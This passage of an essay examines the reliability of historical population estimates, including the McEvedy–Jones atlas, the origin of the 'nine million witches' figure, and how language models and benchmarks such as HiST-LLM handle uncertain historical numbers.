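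The atlas's rounding causes a more technical problem. Statisticians call a measurement error classical if it is unrelated to the true value. When a study tries to explain population, classical errors in the population figures make the result less precise but do not bias it, and economists have used this to defend the data. McEvedy and Jones, however, rounded to the nearest 100,000 below one million, to the nearest 250,000 between one and ten million, and to the nearest 5 million above 100 million. The largest possible rounding error therefore grows from 50,000 people for the smallest countries to 2.5 million for the largest. Guinnane simulated the digits they had rounded away, and the error was detectably related to population in 72 to 94 per cent of his runs, depending on the year and the assumptions.

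Rounding can distort growth rates too. The atlas gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 per cent. Under its rounding rules, the first number stands for anything from 850,000 to 950,000 and the second for anything from 1.125 to 1.375 million, so the rise could be between 18 and 62 per cent. (Guinnane gives a slightly narrower range, 19 to 58.) This error is probably small next to the error from guesswork, which could be far more than 10 per cent. But nobody can dispute the rounding, since McEvedy and Jones stated the rules in their introduction.

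Even classical errors do harm when a study treats population as a possible cause, because noise in a cause makes its effect look smaller. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that population size had no systematic influence on who won battles in early modern Europe. That may be true, or the population figures may have been too poor to reveal an influence.

Economists introduced the last problem themselves when they split the atlas's regions into countries. The atlas divides Africa into 12 regions, but Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who studied whether the potato increased populations in the Old World, had figures for 47 African countries. About three-quarters of those figures came from splitting regions. Guinnane calls the resulting countries clones because all the countries from one region grow at exactly the same rate. A region can be split by giving each country its modern share of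 the total population or by assuming the same density everywhere. For 1500, the equal-density method gives Côte d'Ivoire almost three times as many people as the modern-share method, and Malawi less than a fifth as many.

Guinnane tested both methods on American states, whose true populations are known. For 1900, the fixed-share method, using shares from 1970, gave estimates at least 20 per cent too low for half of the states. The equal-density method gave estimates at least 44 per cent too low for half of them.

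Clones can also make a result look more certain than it is. Nunn and Qian's estimate of the potato's effect was 0.0325, with a standard error of 0.0116. When Guinnane removed the African clones, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.0296, but the standard error rose to 0.0172, too large to rule out an effect of zero. Oddly, removing the clones on every continent raised the estimate to 0.0575 and left it clearly above zero. So the potato may well have increased populations, but the African data provided less evidence than one would expect from the number of countries.

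### The case for using it anyway

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, two of the economists Guinnane criticises, called the atlas and Maddison's data "unparalleled" as comparable estimates for the last 2,000 years. An economist who signed as C.W. gave a fuller defence in a comment that Collins (2013) reproduced in *Is poverty in our genes?*, a post on his blog. C.W. argued that dozens of papers use the atlas, that all historical data contain errors, and that Acemoglu and his colleagues had repeated their 2002 analysis with other population estimates and found no significant difference.

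The number of papers that use the atlas shows only that using it is customary. Repeating the analysis with other estimates is a better argument, but its strength depends on how independent those estimates were. McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones, so agreement with those earlier totals confirms very little, at least for the world as a whole.

Guinnane thinks historians can produce much better figures for many countries, especially after 1500, but have little reason to do so while leading journals accept the old ones. He does not want economists to stop using historical populations. Some users of the atlas have been more careful. Louis Putterman and David Weil, for example, combined its figures for 1500 into 11 large regions because they considered the single-country figures too unreliable.

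### From the atlas to a chart on the web

The atlas's figures reached a wider public through databases. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) presents version 3.2 of HYDE, a Dutch database of population and land use over the past 12,000 years. *Population* (2024), from Our World in Data, the website behind many popular charts of world population, combines a later version of HYDE with figures from Gapminder, an educational foundation. The table traces the atlas's figures through these sources.

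| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas to Maddison's database | Documented | Maddison wrote that he used the atlas "extensively" for the years before 1500 |
| Atlas and Maddison to HYDE 3.2 | Documented | Klein Goldewijk and colleagues name both among their three main sources for the years before 1950 |
| HYDE 3.2 to HYDE 3.3 | Inferred | Version 3.3 is an update, but it has no publication of its own that lists its sources |
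| HYDE 3.3 to Our World in Data, up to 1799 | Documented | Our World in Data lists it as the source |
| Maddison to Gapminder to Our World in Data, 1800–1949 | Documented | Our World in Data describes both steps |
| These websites to language models | Inferred | Most developers do not disclose their training data |

A population estimate can lose its range as it is repeated. HYDE 3.2 puts the world's population in 1 CE at 232 million, with a range of 58 to 406 million. Other published estimates run from 170 to 330 million, but Klein Goldewijk and colleagues deliberately chose a wider range to cover extreme possibilities. Their ranges have no stated probability and seem to follow a rule of thumb, since they extend 75 per cent either way for 1 CE, 60 per cent for 500 and 25 per cent for 1700. For 1000 CE the paper gives 323 million, with a range of 176 to 568 million. An upper end of 468 million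 would fit the rule, so 568 may be a misprint.

Few users of the database will see these ranges. The catalogue entry for version 3.2, *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2*, offers the lower and upper scenarios only by email request. pastclim, a software package for climate researchers, supplies only the middle scenario for version 3.3 (*HYDE_3.3_baseline*). Our World in Data describes its sources at length but mentions no range. Version 3.5 of HYDE followed in June 2025 as *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025). The additions listed by the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network include radiocarbon evidence for the start of farming, which should help with the maps of early farmland.

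### Nine million witches

The atlas's figures are doubtful, but for many countries nobody has a much better number. The claim that Europeans executed nine million witches is simply wrong, and its origin is known. Behringer (1998), in *Neun Millionen Hexen*, traced it to Gottfried Christian Voigt, a lawyer and town official in Quedlinburg in Germany. In 1784 Voigt published an essay against superstition in which he rejected a figure of 100,000 executions, usually credited to Voltaire, and offered his own calculation:

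1. The town's archive had records of 30 trials between 1569 and 1598 that ended in a death sentence. Voigt assumed that some records were missing and raised the number to 40.
2. Forty executions in 30 years make about 133 per century.
3. Quedlinburg had about 11,000 inhabitants and Christian Europe, in his estimate, 71 million. That gives 133 × 71,000,000 ÷ 11,000 = 858,454 executions per century.
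4. He multiplied this by eleven centuries, from about 600 to 1700, and got 9,442,994.

The fourth step introduced most of the error. Historians know of no witch trials in Quedlinburg before 1569, and the seventeenth-century trials there led to no executions. If Voigt had scaled up only his 40 executions, he would have got about 258,000. That is still about five times too high, presumably because the town persecuted witches more severely than most of Europe did.

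At first few writers used the number. The Austrian lawyer Johann Graeff repeated the exact seven-digit figure in 1817 without naming a source, but acknowledged that it might be exaggerated. In 1869 the Viennese theologian Gustav Roskoff wrote of about nine million. Later writers relied on Roskoff, and readers could no longer see that the figure had been extrapolated from one town's archive.

People then used the number to support various causes. Protestant authors used totals in the millions against the Catholic Church. In 1934 Mathilde Ludendorff, a leader of a neo-pagan movement, used the nine million figure against Christianity in general, in a pamphlet with a print run of more than 100,000. An SS research group meanwhile spent nine years collecting evidence from witch trials to use against the churches, and ended up with about 30,000 index cards, many of them duplicates. After the war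 the nine million figure reappeared in the introduction to a German edition of a book by Gerald Gardner, a founder of modern pagan witchcraft, although Gardner's own text does not contain it. In the 1980s the magazine *Stern* spread it further, and some feminist writers gave totals as high as 13 million.

Behringer found each of these claims in print, but he could not always establish who had copied from whom. He thinks Roskoff probably got the number from Graeff, whom Roskoff cites elsewhere, and that the post-war writers took it from Nazi-era literature rather than from Voigt. Both links are inferences. *Stern* gave no source.

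Some authors tried to be moderate. In 1977 Hannsferdinand Döbler reported estimates from 500,000 to 9.5 million and concluded that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. Even the lowest estimate is about ten times too high.

Behringer puts the minimum at about 30,000 executions and recommends an estimate of 40,000 to 50,000, based on many regional studies of court records. Dillinger (2019), in *Germany*, gives almost 25,000 for the German lands, about half of the total, which implies some 50,000 overall. In 1768, a Catholic priest, Jakob Anton Kollmann, had already suggested 30,000 over 140 years. His estimate was far better than Voigt's, but hardly anyone repeated it.

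### What forty copies are worth

Suppose 40 web pages give an ancient empire 60 million inhabitants. They count as 40 sources if their authors worked independently and as one if they all copied the same book. Statisticians can express the cases in between with a formula:

equivalent number of independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors. If each source has an error variance of σ², the average of n sources has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent sources has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

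The table applies it to the 40 pages, assuming that each could be wrong by a factor of two either way.

| Average correlation r | Equivalent independent sources | Range around 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 54–67 million |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 47–76 million |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 37–99 million |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 31–116 million |

Someone who treats the pages as independent when r is 0.9 will give the first range instead of the last and be badly overconfident. More pages would not help, because at r = 0.9 even a million are equivalent to no more than 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, independent sources. In practice nobody knows r for a given figure, and the only way to estimate it even roughly is to find out where each source got its number.

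When databases appear side by side, it is easy to neglect how much they borrow from one another. Our World in Data's *World population, comparison of different historical sources* (2023) includes both the atlas and HYDE, as does the list of six datasets in What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DataHub's *Global Historical Population* has a column of averages next to the figures from the atlas and two other authors. Gapminder, which takes its figure for 1650 from the atlas, says that all early estimates are uncertain but adds that "the numbers from different sources are quite similar". Because of the borrowing, they would be similar even if they were all wrong.

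A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, so it learns to repeat a weak figure that appears often. If 38 of 40 pages complete a sentence about executed witches with "nine million" and two with "50,000", the best prediction gives nine million a probability of 95 per cent. The model is then well calibrated about what the next page will contain, even though nine million is far too high an estimate of the number executed.

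This argument is an inference from how training works. The closest evidence is from Pan and colleagues, who found that models more often give only one side of a disagreement when that side dominates web text.

Developers could weaken the effect by removing identical pages before training, though this does not catch forty writers who each put the same number in their own words. Context could also weaken it. Articles that refute the nine million figure have to mention it, and a model trained on them can learn that the number tends to follow words such as "myth". A famous error may therefore be less of a danger than an obscure one, since many people have explained why nine million is wrong but very few have explained how McEvedy and Jones arrived at the population of medieval Poland.

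### Models as research assistants

Language models now also help to produce the historical record. The researchers behind Seshat, a database on past societies, have used them to collect data because gathering it by hand takes years. Collaborators in Hong Kong had hired more than 100 research assistants for a single archaeological database, and Seshat could not afford to do the same (Zsambok 2026, *Persuasively Wrong*). The models collected crisis events, such as assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings, for 571 states and other political units from the 31st century BCE to the present century, and people then checked the output (Holder 2026, *Unravelling Hallucinations*). The aim was to identify the periods in which kingdoms and empires were falling apart (Reddish 2026, *The Feverish Library*).

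The team reports its results in posts for paying subscribers, but the titles, and Reddish's subtitle "how (not) to do history with LLMs", suggest that the checking was more than a formality.

Checkers can remove false events from a model's list more easily than they can add missing ones. Suppose two kingdoms each had 20 uprisings, and a model lists 18 of them for the kingdom that historians have studied closely and 6 for the other, plus a few false ones for both. A careful checker will delete the false ones, but the less-studied kingdom will still appear to have had a third as many uprisings, and so look more stable. To find the missing uprisings, someone has to search the literature without relying on the list, and the model was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

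The checkers' choice of sources also matters. If a model's claim about an uprising comes from a web page and the checker confirms it on the same page, the two count as roughly one source. A specialist history or a chronicle from the period would be a much better test. It could also show whether a real event has been assigned to the wrong ruler. GPT-3.5 made a similar error when it gave death tolls from other attacks for the airstrikes it was asked about.

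It is documented that the Seshat team collected data in this way, but the rest of the loop is an inference: a researcher publishes model-generated data, websites copy it, and developers train new models on the copies. If that happens, the new models will repeat the figures with more confidence, and a reader who compares old and new models will find that they agree. Behringer could trace the nine million to Voigt because Voigt had printed every step of his arithmetic. Readers could not trace a figure that a model recalled or guessed unless the researchers who used it recorded which model produced it and what they checked it against.

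## Historical scholarship as an answer key

Seshat, the databank whose researchers tried to collect uprisings with language models, has also served as an answer key for testing them. Hauser and colleagues turned part of it into about 36,000 multiple-choice questions on more than 600 past societies. They left out Seshat's numerical variables, such as population, so their scores don't measure whether a model's ranges are wide enough. But Seshat shows how scholars can record both what they know and how well they know it, and an answer key for historical numbers would have to include both.

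### The Seshat databank

To avoid studying only famous empires, the Seshat team first chose three areas, each roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, in each of ten world regions. According to Seshat's *How we work*, complex societies arose early in one of the three (Egypt, for example), late in another (the coast of Ghana) and sometime in between in the third. The team later expanded to 35 areas. For every state or other independent community that controlled an area, researchers record the same features, such as whether it had writing, courts or professional officers. Each entry has a date range, a written explanation and at least one scholarly source.

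The questions in the test, known as HiST-LLM, have four possible answers:

| Code | Basis | Example | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Evidence of presence | A library open to all classes in the Fatimid Caliphate | 47% |
| Inferred present | Indirect evidence of presence | Battle axes in the Indian kingdom of Magadha, 450–605 CE, because a seventh-century account describes infantry drilled in them for generations | 16% |
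| Inferred absent | Indirect evidence of absence | Spear-throwers in Yemen around 1000 BCE, because rock art of warriors does not seem to show them | 17% |
| Absent | Evidence of absence | War dogs in ancient Mexico, because the Spanish introduced them in the sixteenth century | 20% |

Seshat's *Code book* (2021) has a sensible rule for interpreting what the sources don't mention. If a society left many written records and none mentions fiction, a researcher may infer that it had no fiction. If hardly any records survive, the lack of any mention is very weak evidence.

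Research assistants enter most of the data, and historians and archaeologists then review it. When Hauser and colleagues published the test, experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, and assistants had coded the other 22,000 under supervision. The team expects further review to change less than 5 per cent of the data. That estimate comes from experience with entries on social complexity and warfare, so it may be too low for religion, where more depends on interpretation. Even so, errors in the answer key can explain only a small part of the models' low scores.

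### What the 2024 scores measured

Nearly half the correct answers are "present", so a model that always gave that answer would be right 47 per cent of the time. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each code equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (sum of the four shares of correct answers, one for each code) ÷ 4

Always answering "present" would give a balanced accuracy of (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 25 per cent, the same as random guessing. The seven models the researchers tested in August 2024 scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0 per cent (GPT-4 Turbo). Their ordinary accuracy, the percentage of all answers that were correct, was higher, but two models scored lower on it than they would have by always answering "present". Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page of detailed results, gives these two scores as 38.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 44.4 per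 cent for GPT-3.5.

The models had trouble even when the researchers dropped the fine distinction between evidence and inference and used only "present" and "absent". Balanced accuracy was then 57.6 to 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The four-choice scores may be too low because the instructions and the questions labelled the answers differently. The general prompt listed B as "absent", C as "inferred present" and D as "inferred absent", but the questions listed B as "inferred present", C as "inferred absent" and D as "absent". A model that followed the general prompt would have answered B for an absent feature and received no credit. The prompts also included four worked examples that used the questions' order, so most models probably followed that order. Nobody has published a corrected run.

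These results are for models that are now very old. In *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, the Complexity Science Hub wrote that the researchers looked forward to testing newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published newer scores. The Stanford page lists the same seven models. Today's models would very likely do better, but nobody knows by how much.

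GPT-4 Turbo's scores differed moderately between regions. It scored 49.2 per cent on Latin America, 44.4 on Europe, 42.6 on sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 on Oceania. Its scores on single areas varied much more. It scored 54.1 on Susiana, in south-western Iran, and 25.2 on the coast of Ghana, which is no better than guessing.

All seven models did worst, or close to it, on the most recent period. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 55.3 per cent for 8000–6000 BCE to 38.7 per cent for 1500–2000 CE. Many questions about very early societies are easy, so the higher early scores do not show that models know the Stone Age best. Whether people had written fiction around 7500 BCE, for example, is easy to answer because writing came thousands of years later. Population size, however, is easier to establish for 1850 than for 7500 BCE, so the higher early scores give no reason to trust a model's figures for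 early populations.

### The numbers that the test left out

Seshat's population entries would be more useful for testing calibration than its categories. Under the 2021 code book, researchers should enter an uncertain number as a range in square brackets, with 5 per cent of the probability below the range and 5 per cent above it. A population entered as [1,500,000 – 2,000,000] is therefore a 90 per cent interval, the kind a tester would ask a model for. Curly brackets record a disagreement, so {1,500,000; 2,000,000} means one expert favours the lower number and another the higher.

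A model's intervals can be compared with the researchers' ranges in these entries even without true values. Suppose a model answers "1.7 to 1.8 million" for the society in square brackets. The logarithmic width of the researchers' range is ln(2.0/1.5), or 0.29, and the model's is 0.057, a fifth as wide. If a model's intervals were much narrower than the researchers' across hundreds of societies, they would imply that it knew far more than the people who had read the sources. This could in principle be justified if the model combined evidence the researchers had missed, but that seems unlikely to happen hundreds of times.

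Matching the width of the researchers' ranges would not show that a model is calibrated, because those ranges are judgements too and may be too narrow. The ranges can also be ambiguous. Under Seshat's current coding rules, a numerical entry has a lower value, an upper value and a tag such as "confident" or "inferred". If researchers also record a disagreement as a lower and an upper value, a user can't tell whether a range of 1.5 to 2 million means that any number in between is likely or that two experts each defend one end.

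### Marking by rubric

An answer key can also consist of a list of things that a good answer should contain. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, present ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the examinations by which China selected its officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, and some errors cost points:

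score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ points available, or zero if that is negative

Qwen3-235B scored highest of 18 models on the questions that asked for explanation and argument, with 28 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 and GPT-5.2 between 11 and 14. Models were much better at imitating the essays that candidates used to write, a task on which Qwen3-Max scored 87. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. With access to books, they did much better than the models at defining terms and stating facts, while the best models were competitive on reasoning.

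The models' weakest skill was combining rival scholarly views. Most met 2 to 12 per cent of the criteria for it, and the best met 23 per cent. This result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that models tend to give one side of a disagreement, but it rests on just 97 of the 10,891 criteria. The historians also discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently, so the test has few, if any, questions like the one about Rome's population.

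DeepSeek-R1 applied the marking criteria, and its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks on a sample of 50. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also tested and came close to the top, and it may have benefited from marking that suited its style.

Rubrics could still work well for a contested quantity, because historians can agree on what an answer should mention without agreeing on the number. For the population of mainland Italy in 14 CE, a rubric might give 1 point for stating the date and territory, 1 for saying whether slaves are included, 2 for giving both the low and the high count, and 3 for explaining that the counts depend on whom the Roman census covered. It might deduct 3 for presenting either count as settled. "Mainland Italy had 6 million inhabitants in 14 CE, including slaves" would earn 2 points but lose 3, and so score zero. With "but if the census counted only men,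 the number was 15 million or more" added, the answer would earn full marks.

A model can recite a debate without letting it affect its estimate. It could get full marks on the rubric and still give a 90 per cent interval as narrow as 5.9 to 6.1 million. A rubric therefore works best alongside a score for the interval.

### Marking a range when scholars disagree

Scoring an interval requires at least one number to compare it with. The three earlier answers about the peak population of the Roman Empire were 50 to 55 million from A, 40 to 80 million from B and 5 to 200 million from C. Suppose scholars have published just three estimates, of 40, 60 and 100 million.

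The latest estimate is not necessarily the best, but using it as the key is easy and keeps the key up to date. If it is 60 million, B again has the best logarithmic score. In 1939, Kroeber put the population of the Americas in 1492 at 8.4 million. Dobyns put it at 90 to 112.5 million in 1966, and Denevan at 53.9 million in 1992. A model that answered "40 to 80 million" would have been marked wrong under the first two keys and right under the third.

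Using the full published range avoids having to choose among estimates. One way is to give each interval the worst score it could get from any number between 40 and 100 million. C then scores best with 3.69, against 5.16 for B and 12.05 for A. But this method lets the most extreme estimate determine the answer key. Including Scheidel's total of 160 million, which he did not believe himself, would raise B's worst score to 14.56 and leave C's unchanged.

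A weighted pool limits the influence of extreme estimates. The tester scores the interval against each estimate in turn and averages the scores, giving more weight to estimates with better support. With equal weights:

| Estimate treated as true | A: 50–55 million | B: 40–80 million | C: 5–200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 4.56 | 0.69 | 3.69 |
| 60 million | 1.84 | 0.69 | 3.69 |
| 100 million | 12.05 | 5.16 | 3.69 |
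| Average | 6.15 | 2.18 | 3.69 |

B wins again, but this depends on the weights. Suppose historians have ruled out 40 million and the estimate of 100 million has weight w. B's average is then 0.69 + 4.46w, so B loses to C, whose average is 3.69, once w is above about 67 per cent. Restoring the estimate of 40 million would not change that threshold, because B scores the same on 40 million as on 60 million. If those two estimates both derive from one older study, it would be fair to give them the combined weight of a single estimate, which gives 100 million half the weight. B's average then rises to 2.92, and B still wins.

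It matters that the tester averages the scores rather than the estimates, because averaging the estimates would remove their disagreement from the answer key. The logarithmic average of 40, 60 and 100 million is about 62 million, and marking against that number alone would improve A's score from 6.15 to 2.54, removing most of the penalty for ignoring the disagreement.

The main objection to pooling is that it rewards agreement with scholars, who may be overconfident. It can therefore train a model to be overconfident too. With these three estimates, the best answer is 40 to 100 million, which scores 0.92. A model that had good reason to think historians were underestimating their errors, and so answered "30 to 130 million", would get a worse score of 1.47.

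A tester could instead follow Seshat's team, which records disagreements so that researchers can repeat an analysis under each reading. In the table, B scores better than A whichever of the three estimates is true, so the tester can conclude that B's answer is better without settling the debate or choosing any weights. The comparison between B and C does depend on the debate, and the tester could report it that way, although this means some models can't be ranked.

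A tester could also wait for scholars to revise an estimate, then compare the model's earlier answer with the new figure. The model can't have memorised a revision made after its training. But a revision may reflect a change in scholarly fashion rather than better evidence, as the history of the American estimates suggests, and the test could take decades.

Models trained only on old text might shorten the wait for new scholarship to test estimates against. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well language models represent the past, cites talkie, a "vintage" model "from 1930" that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced in 2026. If its training text really stops in 1930, it excludes Kroeber's, Dobyns's and Denevan's figures, and a tester could check today whether the model's population range for the Americas contains them. The tester would learn little about a current chatbot,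 because its training text includes all three.

### Old records, new questions

The objection about fashion disappears if the answer comes from a document. Renda and colleagues' method of calculating averages for random subgroups would work on any old census whose household forms survive:

1. Choose a quantity, such as the number of people in a household.
2. Pick up to three conditions at random, such as the county, the occupation of the head of the household and that person's place of birth.
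3. Find all the households that meet the conditions, and start again if there are too few.
4. Calculate the average and ask the model for a 90 per cent interval.

The result is a definite number about a past society, and probably no one has published it. For questions closer to population size, a tester could add up the inhabitants of a random set of villages. The question should be how many people the forms list, because a census that missed 7 per cent of the population gives a firm count only of the people it recorded.

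In the original method, Renda and colleagues kept a subgroup only if each condition moved the average by at least 5 per cent, to make sure that the conditions mattered. This step is better left out. It makes the questions more interesting but also selects unusual groups. A model that reasonably estimates most groups to be close to the overall average would show lower coverage on these questions than on groups picked at random.

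A harder version could imitate the work of a historian who has no census. The tester would give the model only a few facts, such as a town's area and the number of baptisms in its parish register, ask how many people lived there, and mark the answer against a census the model hasn't seen. The tester should change the town's name so that the model can't recall its population. This would test the reasoning used to estimate the populations of uncounted societies, but in a place where the population is known.

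Newly found registers are another source of firm answers. When an unknown tax list turns up in an archive, researchers could ask models how many households it contains before anyone publishes the count. But a reliable test of calibration needs many registers. If a model's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only 80 per cent of the time, there is about a 21 per cent chance that they will contain at least 18 of 20 answers and make the model look well calibrated. With 100 registers, the chance that they will contain at least 90 answers is below 1 per cent, but archives rarely yield that many new registers in a short time. Many registers also cover only part of the population. A list of taxpayers shows how many people paid tax, but historians must still estimate the total population.

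Testers could use the same finds to check historians' estimates. If scholars had published ranges for towns' populations before the registers came to light, testers could count how often those ranges contained the real number. If only 60 per cent did, anyone using a pool of published estimates as an answer key would know to widen its ranges.

### Memorised answers

A public answer key eventually becomes training text. Hauser and colleagues used only services that kept their questions away from AI companies, and they considered memorisation a minor problem because the test measures factual knowledge. But the full set of questions and answers has been free to download since January 2025, as Complexity Science Hub's *HiST-LLM* (2025). If a model from 2026 scored 80 per cent, readers could not tell from the score alone whether it had learned more history or memorised the answers.

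This is a risk for history tests in general. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five of them and found that scores fall sharply on questions the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Scores also fall sharply when a test moves from Western to global history, or from multiple choice to open answers.

Memorised answers make a model's intervals look both sharp and calibrated. A tester can check for this by drawing questions from one census, half about totals that the census office published and half about newly calculated ones. If the model's 90 per cent intervals contain 95 per cent of the published totals and 65 per cent of the new ones, its good results come from recall. Keeping the questions private also helps, but the household forms may be online, and a model with a search tool could in principle calculate the new totals from them. The questions would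 then no longer test what the model does when it can't find the number.

Model output can also end up in the answer key. Hauser and colleagues suggest that their dataset could help train models to collect further historical data. If a future key included model-generated entries without thorough checking, a similar model would get credit for repeating the errors in them.

### Whose scholarship?

Seshat's sources are mostly in English, so "the published range" for a disputed number may be only the range published in English. Suppose English-language estimates of a kingdom's population run from 2 to 3 million and a Chinese archaeologist has argued for 5 million. A model trained on both literatures that answers "2 to 5 million" scores worse than one trained only on the English literature that answers "2 to 3 million", even though the wider range is better informed.

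Bias in the key can also hide bias in the models. If both draw on the same English books, their answers will match, and high scores for a region may simply mean that both leave out the local scholarship. Hauser and colleagues expect their test to become harder for Latin America, China, Japan, Egypt and the Middle East as they add work in other languages. The models did best on average on Latin America in 2024, so that result in particular may not last.

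The obvious remedy is to have local experts write the answer key. Gao and colleagues' historians worked from 125 references, many of them in Chinese, and *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) takes its questions from Poland's school-leaving exam in history. On the Chinese questions, several Chinese models did much better than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the best Chinese model, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to what it has learned.

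### From counted to uncounted societies

All the tests with firm answers concern documented societies, and failure on them is stronger evidence about a model's estimates for poorly documented societies than success is. If a model's 90 per cent intervals contain only 60 per cent of the answers for well-documented villages, there is little reason to trust its interval for a kingdom known from a few ruins. The model might compensate by giving wider ranges for obscure places, but anyone who relies on that should have to demonstrate it. If the intervals contain 90 per cent of the village answers, this shows only that the model is well calibrated where the evidence is good.

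Testers can narrow this gap by gradually removing evidence from the documented cases. They could give a model a town's area, baptisms and tax list and ask for a 90 per cent interval, then ask again without the tax list, and again without the baptisms. A well-calibrated model would widen its interval each time and keep its coverage near 90 per cent. If coverage fell to 80 and then 65 per cent, it would be unreasonable to expect it to recover for societies with even less evidence. If it stayed at 90 throughout, a reader would have some reason to trust the model's interval for a place where only the area is known.

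Some doubt would remain, because a census town differs from an ancient city even with its records removed. Its people had the household sizes and building habits of a literate, taxed society, and a model that learned about population density from such towns could be wrong in the same direction about all uncounted cities. Historians who estimate Rome's population from the density of Pompeii face much the same problem.
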